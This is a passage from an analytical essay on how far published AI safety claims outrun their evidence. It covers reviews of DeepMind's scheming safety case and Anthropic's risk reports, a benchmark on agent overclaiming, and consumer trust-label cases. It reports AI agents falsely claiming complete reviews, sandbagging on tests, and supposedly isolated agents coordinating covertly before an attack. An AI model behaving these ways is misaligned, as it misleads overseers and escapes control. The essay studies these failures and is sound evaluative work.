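| Scope | Payments of up to $5,000 that the buyer's purchasing agent sends through the gate from 1 May to 31 October. |
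| Evidence 1 | The gate stopped all forty attacks that our testers made on version 2.3. |
| Evidence 2 | A code review found that the gate takes every payment detail from the approval in the finance system. |
| Evidence 3 | The bank received 183 payments from the gate in April. The buyer's auditor matched each one to a receipt and an approval. |
| Assumption 1 | Only the gate can sign its receipts. *Owner:* our security team, which compares the key's record of use with the receipts every week. |
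| Assumption 2 | Approvals from a clerk's account come from that clerk. *Owner:* the buyer's IT department, which requires a security token. |
| Assumption 3 | The agent cannot change approvals in the finance system. *Owner:* the buyer's system administrator, who tests this every month. |
| Non-claim 1 | We do not show that an invoice is genuine. Phone the supplier on a number you already have. |
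| Non-claim 2 | We do not show that the clerk read the invoice. Review a sample of approvals. |
| Non-claim 3 | We do not cover payments that bypass the gate, such as card purchases. Check the card statements. |
| Non-claim 4 | A receipt does not show that the money arrived. Check with the bank or the supplier. |
| Non-claim 5 | A receipt does not show which language model proposed the payment. Ask the model's host for an attestation. |
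| Residual doubt | Our forty attacks may have missed a flaw. The test report lists what we tried and why we stopped. The buyer's finance director accepted this doubt on 20 April, because the buyer will compare the bank's records with the approvals every week. |
| What would prove us wrong | One payment from the gate, within this scope, that has no matching approval. |
| Review | We will review this statement if the gate's software changes, the buyer adds an agent or a way to pay, the finance system changes, someone steals a key or token, or an unapproved payment appears. It expires on 31 October. |

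Each non-claim is a complete sentence about something a buyer might otherwise believe, followed by where to find the missing evidence. A clerk who read "No warranty as to fitness or completeness" would not know to phone the supplier, although that wording would be legally broader. The statement also avoids the words "verified" and "safe", which the old slogan used.

The statement names a policy, a period and records from separate writers, as Zhao advises for auditable claims. If the vendor also sold the fraud monitor, it could attach the kind of licensing statement Li and colleagues propose.

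The vendor would publish the same statement as a file with a fixed label for every row, and put the file's hash in each receipt. A buyer's program could then find the statement that was in force when the gate signed the receipt. If a clerk asked the program whether an invoice was genuine, it would return "not claimed" and show the advice to phone the supplier. If the security team's comparison of the key's use was missing for a week, the program would report the check as withheld and name the team to contact.

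The program could also compare the version number in the statement with the one in the gate's attestation. If the vendor installed version 2.4, the numbers would differ, and the program would stop treating the claim as supported. It could not determine whether the old tests still applied to the new software or whether the five non-claims were still the right ones, so somebody would have to review the changes and sign a new statement.

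## How far do published safety claims go beyond their evidence?

The payment gate and its statement are invented, but outsiders have checked several real safety claims. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong and colleagues, May 2025) presents one of them, Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Six outside reviewers examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026).

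### DeepMind's argument and its reviewers

DeepMind's argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what it is and where it is running.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, and DeepMind does not have to prove the much harder claim that the model has no harmful goals. DeepMind supports the first premise with published research and its own threat analysis, and the second by testing the model on tasks that stand in for the real abilities.

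The reviewers praised the paper's clear claim, its thoughtful tests and DeepMind's decision to release those tests publicly. They also found the paper more open about the reasons its argument might fail than most companies' public justifications for releasing a model.

Each reviewer spent about one day a week on the project for three months. They first read the paper separately and wrote down their doubts. Many of the problems they reported were already on these lists, so even a short reading by several people can be worthwhile. They then checked the logic, worked out ways the model could cause harm, looked for counter-examples and built three counter-cases. They used Assurance 2.0, which one of them, Bloomfield, had helped devise.

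The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which explained what it meant by the top claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. The main text of the review does not report any reply from DeepMind to the criticisms.

### What the claim left undefined

In DeepMind's diagram of the argument, the top claim is that a model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The text is more cautious, usually referring to severe harm from scheming, and the abstract calls the model "almost certainly incapable" of it. The reviewers understood the diagram's broader wording to be deliberate, because DeepMind assumed human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. Someone who saw only the diagram could think the claim also covered accidents and misuse by criminals.

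The reviewers also found that the paper left important terms open:

| Term | What DeepMind specified | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Examples such as cyberattacks | How much damage counts as severe |
| The system | The models it tested | Whether the claim covers the model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards |
| The environment | "Internal deployment" | Whether this means DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android |
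| Duration | Immediate successors within four months | What change in the model would end the claim sooner |

In another paper, DeepMind wrote that society should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers answer that until society agrees, the developer has to define the term, because nobody can check a claim about an undefined harm. In their own work, they defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

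DeepMind did not tie the four-month limit to anything measurable, such as a test result that would end the claim early. This is a serious problem because its argument relied on the models lacking certain abilities, and DeepMind was probably improving some of them. Developers want models to understand their situation and plan creatively because these abilities make the models more useful.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had meant it only as research. The model's documentation cites the safety case, but DeepMind later described this approach to misalignment as exploratory in its safety framework. The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a release decision. If DeepMind meant it as a template, some of the gaps matter less, because later safety cases would be expected to fill them.

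### Severe harm without stealth

The first premise depends on the idea that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are extremely good at hiding what they do. The reviewers offer two counter-examples:

- In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in the UK alone were $2 billion or more.
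- In August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million.

The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures were both accidents in which people had access to an important system and the usual checks failed. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike's meets it, and one counter-example is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. These accidents show that a harmful change need not be cleverly disguised to get approved, though not how often a scheming model could get one approved.

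The reviewers also found that DeepMind's labels overstated its evidence. DeepMind labelled the support for this idea "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short comparison between AI systems and human employees, with no formal threat model or worked example. DeepMind cited "expert consensus" to support the need for situational awareness. The reviewers judged that the cited papers show at most that such awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, not that a model below some basic level of it is harmless.

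To assess the second premise, the reviewers asked whether each set of test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the two abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks them in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The reviewers gave no numerical estimates because the probabilities would have been highly subjective.

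DeepMind had listed some defeaters itself and called them important, but expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted these defeaters as residual doubts. They found no estimate of the risk from any of them and no explanation of why that risk was acceptable. They therefore considered the case incomplete and did not try to assess overall confidence in it.

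The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, an approach they recommend to counter the developer's own bias. This could make them too harsh, but readers can check most of their criticisms against DeepMind's published paper. The criticisms show that DeepMind stated a conclusion about every severe harm based on evidence of poor results on particular tests. They do not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

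### Accepting a conclusion but not its argument

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times since October 2025. Each time, it accepted the overall conclusion that the risk was low or very low, but it often disagreed with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted a similar conclusion about Opus 4.6 but called several of the supporting claims weak. The main disagreement was about whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough to detect misbehaviour and whether the model had recognised them as tests. METR accepted the conclusion partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks.

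METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included an internal survey about the use of its models. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it was small and its questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

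Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", the kind of mistake that Toraman's four results should prevent. More fundamentally, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could fully automate that research.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion about automated R&D in Anthropic's risk report if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. The lack of reports is weaker evidence than the tests, because a company could keep such a success secret. Anthropic then planned changes to its report, but METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found the report's evidence inadequate.

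Anthropic's conclusion was probably true, but its report had not established it. A reader who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states, as the third claim in its argument about misalignment, that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general and is not yet known to Anthropic is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the current models and tests of their alignment. Two of these claims are that such misalignment is "unlikely", and the other two are that it is only "somewhat unlikely".

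Several moderate pieces of evidence can together justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. For example, if earlier models had behaved well because they recognised Anthropic's tests, both the experience with those models and the current tests could be misleading.

Anthropic lists four limitations of this argument, including that models may be better at covert action, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. These are doubts about what the argument claims, because Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, which would be wrong if the first limitation were true. Anthropic lists considerations outside the argument's scope separately, which helps readers distinguish doubts about its claims from things it does not claim.

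Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says they questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

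In the most recent review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. Low current risk therefore does not show that a company has correctly judged how close its models are to a warning threshold.

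For this review METR had much more access, including extensive private data. The accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

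Readers can retrace most of the reasoning in the DeepMind review, although it draws on almost no private information. METR saw a great deal of private information in November, but readers have to trust its judgment, though the table at least shows them where.

### When isolation fails

Some of Anthropic's claims depend on its monitors and sandboxes limiting any harm. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic may have fixed them before August.

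*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents communicated and worked together before attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 of these agents, which were said to be isolated, had used an unsanctioned message board. Any safety argument that assumed the agents were isolated had lost its support, however good the rest of its evidence was.

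### How common are unsupported claims?

DeepMind and Anthropic publish unusually detailed arguments, so reviews of their work say little about more ordinary documents. Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance* (2026), looked at 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. They came from 68 model cards, which are documents that accompany AI models, on Hugging Face, and from 24 reports by HELM, a project that compares language models. Mahule graded each claim on a three-point scale aligned with the work of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation:

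| Claims | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 412 | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims only | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

Safety claims had the least support. The 95% interval for the share of all claims that were well supported runs from 33.5% to 42.8%. This interval accounts for which claims were sampled, but not for the possibility that another person would have graded them differently. An unsubstantiated claim may still be true, since the grades describe what a reader can verify from the document. For example, a small team may have run a good safety test and never published the results.

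### What laws ask tests to prove

Policymakers, like developers, expect too much of the evidence. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that laws and official guidelines increasingly require evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, while evaluators mostly test its behaviour. A model that hides an objective throughout a test produces the same results as a model that never had one. Zhao's example of two histories that leave the same log illustrates the same problem.

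Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim *fragile* if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence does not support the claim. METR's November conclusions are fragile for most readers under the first condition, because they cannot reproduce the check. Seth and Sankarapu stress that a fragile claim may be true and useful.

They examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. Seventeen are rules or guidelines from 13 jurisdictions, and the other four are there for comparison. For each one, they compared two levels on a five-step scale that starts with observing a model's behaviour and goes up through its documentation to its internal workings:

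- *A* is the access that the evidence accepted under the rules assumes.
- *V* is the access that independent evaluators can usually get.

They rated a case green if V was at least as high as A, amber if V was lower but special access arrangements could close the gap, and red if the tools evaluators now use could not close it. Of the seven cases they discussed in detail, California's SB-53 law was red, Singapore's testing scheme was partly green and partly amber, and the other five, including the EU's AI Act, were amber.

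These ratings involve a lot of judgment, as Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge. They list the Council of Europe's AI convention and an OECD recommendation as assuming only behavioural access, which evaluators already have. Their stated rule would make both green, but they rate them amber. They also list SB-53 and the EU's AI Act with the same assumed access but give them different colours. Seth and Sankarapu report that their overall result holds under plausible changes to the disputed ratings. The argument about hidden objectives is still more convincing than the ratings.

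That argument rules out proof, but tests can still provide evidence. A model that tries to hide an objective may fail, so a hidden objective becomes less likely if a long series of well-designed tests finds no sign of one. The DeepMind reviewers' grades of "moderate" and "weak" describe this better than saying only that tests cannot verify the claim. Seth and Sankarapu themselves accept behavioural tests for narrower properties, such as bias or whether a model has a particular ability.

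Seth and Sankarapu would add evidence from inside the model, such as the probes that Li and colleagues used. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. These methods require access to a model's internals, which evaluators rarely have, and Seth and Sankarapu do not think they are mature enough to close the gap alone.

### Agents that overstate what they checked

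Companies increasingly ask AI agents to do reviews of this kind, so the agents' own claims also need checking. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., September 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, which measures whether an agent read the files it was asked to review and whether it reported this honestly.

The researchers gave twelve models five tasks, such as checking a billing service for security problems or a set of mathematical proofs for errors. All the files for a task fitted within each model's context window, and nothing prevented the model from reading them. The instructions did not encourage cheating, and they included a request to explain what the review covered.

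A program then searched the record of each run for lines that appeared in only one file. If the agent had seen a single such line, the file counted as read. This standard is very lenient, because an agent that saw only the first line of a long file could get credit for reading all of it. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the results with what the agent had reported.

| What happened | Runs | Share |
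|---|---|---|
| The agent read at least one line of every file. | 366 | 32.1% |
| It skipped files and admitted it. | 152 | 13.3% |
| It skipped files and did not mention it. | 213 | 18.7% |
| It skipped files and claimed a complete review. | 409 | 35.9% |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two outcomes misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of the 774 incomplete reviews, and the share ranges from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed completeness in only 8 of 100 runs, but it left the gap unmentioned in another 54. A test that counted only false statements would have ranked it the most honest of the twelve models.

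An agent's claim to have completed a review was also weak evidence that it had. Agents made this claim falsely in 409 runs and could have made it truthfully in at most 366, so at least 53% of the claims were false, even by the lenient standard.

Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each set of files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. The skipped files probably explain much of this difference. An agent that admitted skipping them might have missed just as many defects, but its user would have known to look again.

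In a separate experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues told some agents to divide the work among *subagents*, other agents that report back to them. This increased the share of files they read, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

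The rates come from five file-review tasks, so they may not apply to other work or to the newer models companies have since released. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code and contributed only 40 runs. The measurement also depends on complete records, because an accurate report would have looked false if the record had missed a file the agent read. Smyth and colleagues reduced this risk by collecting the subagents' records too.

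Suppose the company in the payment example asks an agent to review all 183 of April's invoices for fraud, and the agent reports that it checked every one and found nothing suspicious. Before treating this as evidence about all 183, the company should compare the list of invoices with a record of the files the agent opened, kept outside the agent's control. If the agent opened only 120, nobody has checked the other 63. The record shows only that the agent opened those 120 files, so the company would still need to test the agent with fake invoices, as with the fraud monitor.

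## How does overclaiming change what people trust?

If an agent falsely reports that it checked all 183 invoices, the harm depends on whether the company spot-checks some invoices anyway or pays them all. Overclaiming could lead to bad decisions in three ways. People may read a narrow guarantee as a broad one, badges may appeal most to the vendors who least deserve trust, and people may drop other safeguards because they think a tool already protects them.

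Most of the evidence comes from web browsing, online shopping and military aviation, not from tools that oversee AI. The closest cases are a weapons scanner and a detector of AI-written text. The makers of both settled with a US regulator over their advertising.

### The browser padlock

For years, web browsers showed a padlock beside the address of any site that encrypted its connection with visitors. Encryption stops an eavesdropper from reading a card number on its way to a shop, but it doesn't stop a fraudulent shop from keeping the money, since a fraudster can encrypt a site too.

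In an online survey of 1,880 people, *It builds trust with the customers* (2022) found that 89% had misconceptions about what the padlock meant. Google wrote in 2021 that people often took the padlock to mean a site was trustworthy, and that only 11% of participants in a recent study could identify its meaning. The two figures add up to 100%, so they may come from the same survey and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

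The 89% includes every kind of misconception, not just the belief that a padlock meant an honest site. Only 23% to 44% of respondents mentioned the padlock when asked to judge trustworthiness. Those who did said that a missing padlock would put them off a purchase, but the purchase was hypothetical. The survey is therefore good evidence that people were confused, but weaker evidence that the confusion cost anyone money.

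Respondents who had noticed the padlock also felt reassured when they saw a longer description of the connection's security. That description could be entirely accurate without containing any information about the seller.

Google announced in the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) that it would replace the lock icon in Chrome. The misunderstanding was so common, according to the passage Thurrott quotes, that the FBI and other organisations published guidance saying that the lock does not mean a website is safe. Google chose a "tune" icon, which looks like a pair of sliders, partly because it "does not imply 'trustworthy'", as quoted in Helme's *It's been a really long time coming*. On iPhones, Google planned to remove the lock without replacing it. To find out whether the change worked, someone would have to ask users of the new icon what they think it means.

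A green tick beside the word "verified" on a payment receipt could mislead people as the padlock did. It shows that a technical check succeeded, and a clerk sees it just when deciding whether to pay. The comparison holds better for a busy clerk than for an auditor, who has time to read the vendor's documents and a duty to question them. Jin and colleagues gave a similar warning about proof that a guardrail ran, but their warning does not measure how users interpret such a proof.

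### Seals that attracted the wrong sites

*Adverse selection* happens when an offer appeals most to the people the other side least wants to attract. A dishonest shop may gain a great deal from a seal of approval, while a well-known, honest shop gains little because its customers already trust it. If the issuer does not check applicants closely, dishonest shops can end up overrepresented among those that display the seal.

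In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman tested this on the seals issued by TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of websites. The data covered more than 500,000 popular sites listed by a major internet provider. Edelman judged whether each site was trustworthy using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a separate service that assessed websites' safety. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy by these ratings, compared with 2.5% of the other sites.

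A shopper who knew only that a site had the seal should therefore have trusted it slightly less. But almost 95% of the certified sites were not rated untrustworthy, so the seal was far from proof of fraud. The gap remained when Edelman compared only "complex" commercial sites, so it probably didn't arise just because certified sites did more complicated business. Edelman contrasts TRUSTe with BBBOnline, a competing scheme with somewhat stricter requirements.

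TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, replying that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Neither claim shows how the sites behaved after certification, so the reply doesn't answer Edelman's result.

A better objection is that TRUSTe's standards concerned privacy, so a site could have met them and still earned a bad SiteAdvisor rating for some other reason. In that case, the seal was accurate and shoppers inferred too much from it. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. The comparison also cannot show why each site wanted a seal. Dishonest owners may have sought it out, or TRUSTe may have failed to remove them.

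Some AI products meet the conditions for adverse selection. Any vendor can sign its receipts and advertise them as "verified", which costs little and involves no outside check of the payments. But the buyer of a payment gate is usually a company that can ask for test reports and a trial period, which few online shoppers can do. Researchers could repeat Edelman's comparison by counting incidents among AI agents with and without a particular badge. They would need incident reports from someone other than the vendors. Otherwise, the agents that look safest might be the ones whose vendors report the fewest incidents.

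### A safety case that started from its conclusion

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force lost the Nimrod patrol aircraft XV230 after it refuelled in the air. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, examined a safety case for the Nimrod that engineers had finished in 2005. According to extracts from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

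The people who worked on the safety case widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, this assumption reduced the work to paperwork and box-ticking. The finished case was full of errors and missed the key dangers, including a risk of catastrophic fire.

Thirty years of flying is good evidence that an aircraft does not fail often, but much weaker evidence against a rare fire, since the aircraft could have flown just as long with the fault that causes one. The Nimrod's later flights also did not closely resemble its earlier ones. In a speech that Judiciary UK published as *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave described heavier use of the Nimrod from the late 1990s and growing maintenance problems as it aged.

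The review partly supports the idea that people relax once they have an assurance document. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the safety case as giving a false sense of security and diverting resources from managing safety. A second Nimrod safety case cost over £3 million in consultancy fees. The article also quotes Lord Cullen, who led an inquiry into a rail crash, as saying that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

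But the assumption of safety came before the safety case, so the safety case cannot have created it, though it may have made it harder to challenge. The review's main conclusion is that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. This does not show that engineers read the case and then cancelled an inspection. Haddon-Cave also blamed funding cuts and reorganisation, and nobody can separate the effects of these causes by studying one accident.

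The comparison with the Nimrod is close for AI safety cases, because they are the same kind of document as the Nimrod's safety case and their writers can make the same mistake. It is looser for the payment gate. A finance team that trusts the gate could stop comparing the bank statement with the approvals each week, which is the check most likely to expose a payment that bypassed the gate. The Nimrod shows that this is a reasonable worry, but not how often it happens.

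### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies sells Evolv Express, a walk-through scanner that uses AI to look for weapons. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv of deceptive advertising. More than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners, according to the FTC. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) is the source of the allegations about the test report.

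| What Evolv advertised, according to the FTC | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|
| The scanner detects all weapons. | It missed several weapons in schools, reportedly including a seven-inch knife that an attacker used to stab a student in October 2022. |
| It ignores harmless personal items. | It flagged laptops, binders and water bottles. |
| It reduces false alarms. | After the stabbing, school officials made the scanner more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. |
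| It cuts labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. | Evolv later offered a more sensitive setting, and said that it might require extra staff. |
| A "fully independent third party" validated it. | Evolv helped the testers design the experiment, worked with them to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored lunches at their conferences. |

The first three rows involve a trade-off that any monitor faces. Making a scanner more sensitive raises its recall but usually makes it flag more harmless items too. A buyer needs both error rates at the same setting. Otherwise, a vendor could quote the detection rate from a sensitive setting and the false alarm rate from a lax one.

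The last row matters most for anyone who relies on outside tests. NBC Chicago reported that the test report posted online gave a detection rate of only 58% for knives. The scanner detected most guns but missed two very small handguns on two attempts. If the FTC's allegation is true, even these figures come from a report that Evolv helped edit.

Evolv settled with the FTC through an agreed order, which was attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). A judge signed it on 5 December 2024. In the order, Evolv neither admits nor denies the allegations, so it is not a finding that they are true. However, the BBC reported that its own investigations had shown the claim to detect all weapons to be false.

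Under the order, Evolv must have reliable evidence before it makes any claim about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or test results. Qualified people must have produced that evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The rule also covers claims that Evolv only implies, including through a product's name. By that standard, a vendor couldn't defend the name "verified safe payments" by saying it never explicitly promised that invoices were genuine.

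The order also required Evolv to let some schools cancel their contracts. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supported the complaint but argued that the FTC had no legal authority to require the cancellation option. Ferguson thought the FTC did have that authority, but only just.

SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* reports that Evolv said the FTC had challenged only some of its past marketing, not the "core efficacy" of its products. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint, which, by Ferguson's account, alleged that the scanner did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings.

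### Workado's detector of AI-written text

Workado sold a program for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised more than 98% accuracy across all types of text from AI programs such as ChatGPT. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company lacked evidence for this claim. The agency alleged that the model behind the detector had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing text. In tests on non-academic text written by AI, the detector was around 53% accurate.

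If the tests included only AI-written text, as that wording suggests, 53% is the share of those texts the detector caught (its recall), and tossing a coin would have caught nearly as many. The FTC described the same figure in an earlier announcement as accuracy on "general-purpose content", which could include human writing. On either reading, the detector was close to useless for what customers bought it to do.

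Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* reports that the FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025. The order settles allegations, as Evolv's did. It requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and report on its compliance.

The proposed order also required Workado to publish a description of its supporting evidence within a day of making a claim. This would help buyers see the basis for the claim, but a company could comply without stating what the evidence does not establish, so such a rule does not replace non-claims.

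The FTC's approach to AI companies has since changed in some respects. In December 2025, after the White House told it to review all its orders, it cancelled its order against Rytr, a seller of AI writing tools. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* explains that the agency now considers that the alleged facts did not show a violation of the law, and that the order burdened AI innovation. But the FTC still pursues false claims about AI. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over allegations that they falsely claimed to offer an "Active Listening" AI marketing service.

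Evolv's scanner uses AI to screen people, and Workado's detector examines finished text, so neither oversees an AI agent. The cases are still more relevant to AI monitors than the padlock is, because they concern what a vendor may claim about a detector's error rates and tests. They provide less evidence about trust. The FTC alleged that Evolv's claims led schools to buy the scanners, but nobody compared those schools with similar ones that had seen accurate advertising.

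### Do labels make people trust AI more?

Experiments on trust labels and certificates have produced mixed results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes research on online shopping that at first found labels did not increase trust, but years later found them highly effective. It also cites a study in which labels increased trust in AI. But *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), which concerns programs that give investment advice, cites a 2024 study that found AI certification labels had no effect. It also mentions a 2008 study in which labels had no effect, possibly because participants did not know what the labels meant.

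One proposed explanation is a "trust tipping point". *Formal verification for robo-advisors* describes it as a threshold of perceived trustworthiness below which a label can increase trust and above which it adds nothing. *Bridging the Communication Gap* instead describes the theory as predicting that labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and do little at either extreme. The two versions differ on systems that seem very untrustworthy. If the first is right, a misleading label would do the most harm on these systems, because it would win over people whose suspicion was justified, whereas if the second is right, those people would mostly ignore it.

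Asking people how much they trust a system may also be the wrong way to measure how a claim affects them. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* raises the possibility that a certificate changes how people invest without changing the trust they report. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found nearly the reverse in an experiment that randomly assigned 2,610 people to no label or one of three warning labels, using an AI system that was too eager to agree with its users. The two stronger warnings slightly lowered trust in the system's performance (by 0.11 standard deviations) and moral trust (by 0.16 to 0.18), but did little to make people less susceptible to its advice.

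The main question for the payment gate is whether a clerk who sees "verified" still opens the invoice. Studies of AI advice and online shopping can only suggest an answer, because a clerk has a professional duty to check and may face consequences for missing a fraud. A company could test this by showing the badge to only some of its clerks and comparing how many invoices each group opens.

### What happens when people learn of an overclaim

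*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of labels that identify AI-generated images, found that users' trust in the labels was fragile if the labels were sometimes wrong. The study leaves to future research how trust changes as people see such labels repeatedly. Errors in image labels are also easier to notice than errors in most oversight tools, because people sometimes know for themselves whether a photograph is real.

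Evolv's customers seem to have reacted much less strongly. Of the 65 school customers that could cancel, 60 kept their contracts, according to Evolv (2025). Four of the 65 bought more scanners after the settlement. The five that cancelled had 24 scanners in total, and all five asked to keep using them until the end of the school year.

Evolv describes the 60 customers as having "elected to retain" their contracts. But the notice that the order required Evolv to send stated that schools did not have to do anything to stay. A school would therefore count as having chosen to keep the scanner even if it had lost confidence in it but had no replacement, or if nobody had dealt with the email. The notice also stated only that the FTC considered some of Evolv's marketing misleading. It linked to more information but did not itself mention missed knives or the disputed test report. The 92% retention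 rate is therefore a poor measure of how many customers still believed the claims.

The offer to cancel went to schools that had relatively little experience with the scanner when they bought it. It excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added more after using their first ones for over 45 days. The schools that could cancel may therefore have relied more on Evolv's advertising, which makes it more notable that so few canceled.

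In a separate class action, investors alleged that Evolv had misled the market about its main product, testing, contracts and accounts. Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026) reports that Evolv agreed to pay $15 million, about 9% of the estimated maximum damages. The court gave preliminary approval on 16 April 2026 and set a final hearing for 24 September, according to Kessler Topaz's *Evolv Technologies Holdings, Inc. Securities Fraud Class Action*. Because the claims also involved contracts and accounts, the payment does not show how much investors cared about the scanner's accuracy.

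Evolv also kept gaining new customers, adding 70 in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). It might have gained more without the FTC's action, or its products and advertising might have improved.

Lawrence Fernandez, who runs security for a school district that kept using Evolv's scanners, told Hunterbrook in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* that the FTC's report "doesn't mean anything to us because we work with Evolv every day". Daily experience is good evidence about queues, false alarms and the weapons the scanner finds, but poor evidence about the weapons it misses, since those raise no alert. To measure how many weapons it misses, the district would have to send testers through with hidden knives.

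## Does stating limits correct people's trust?

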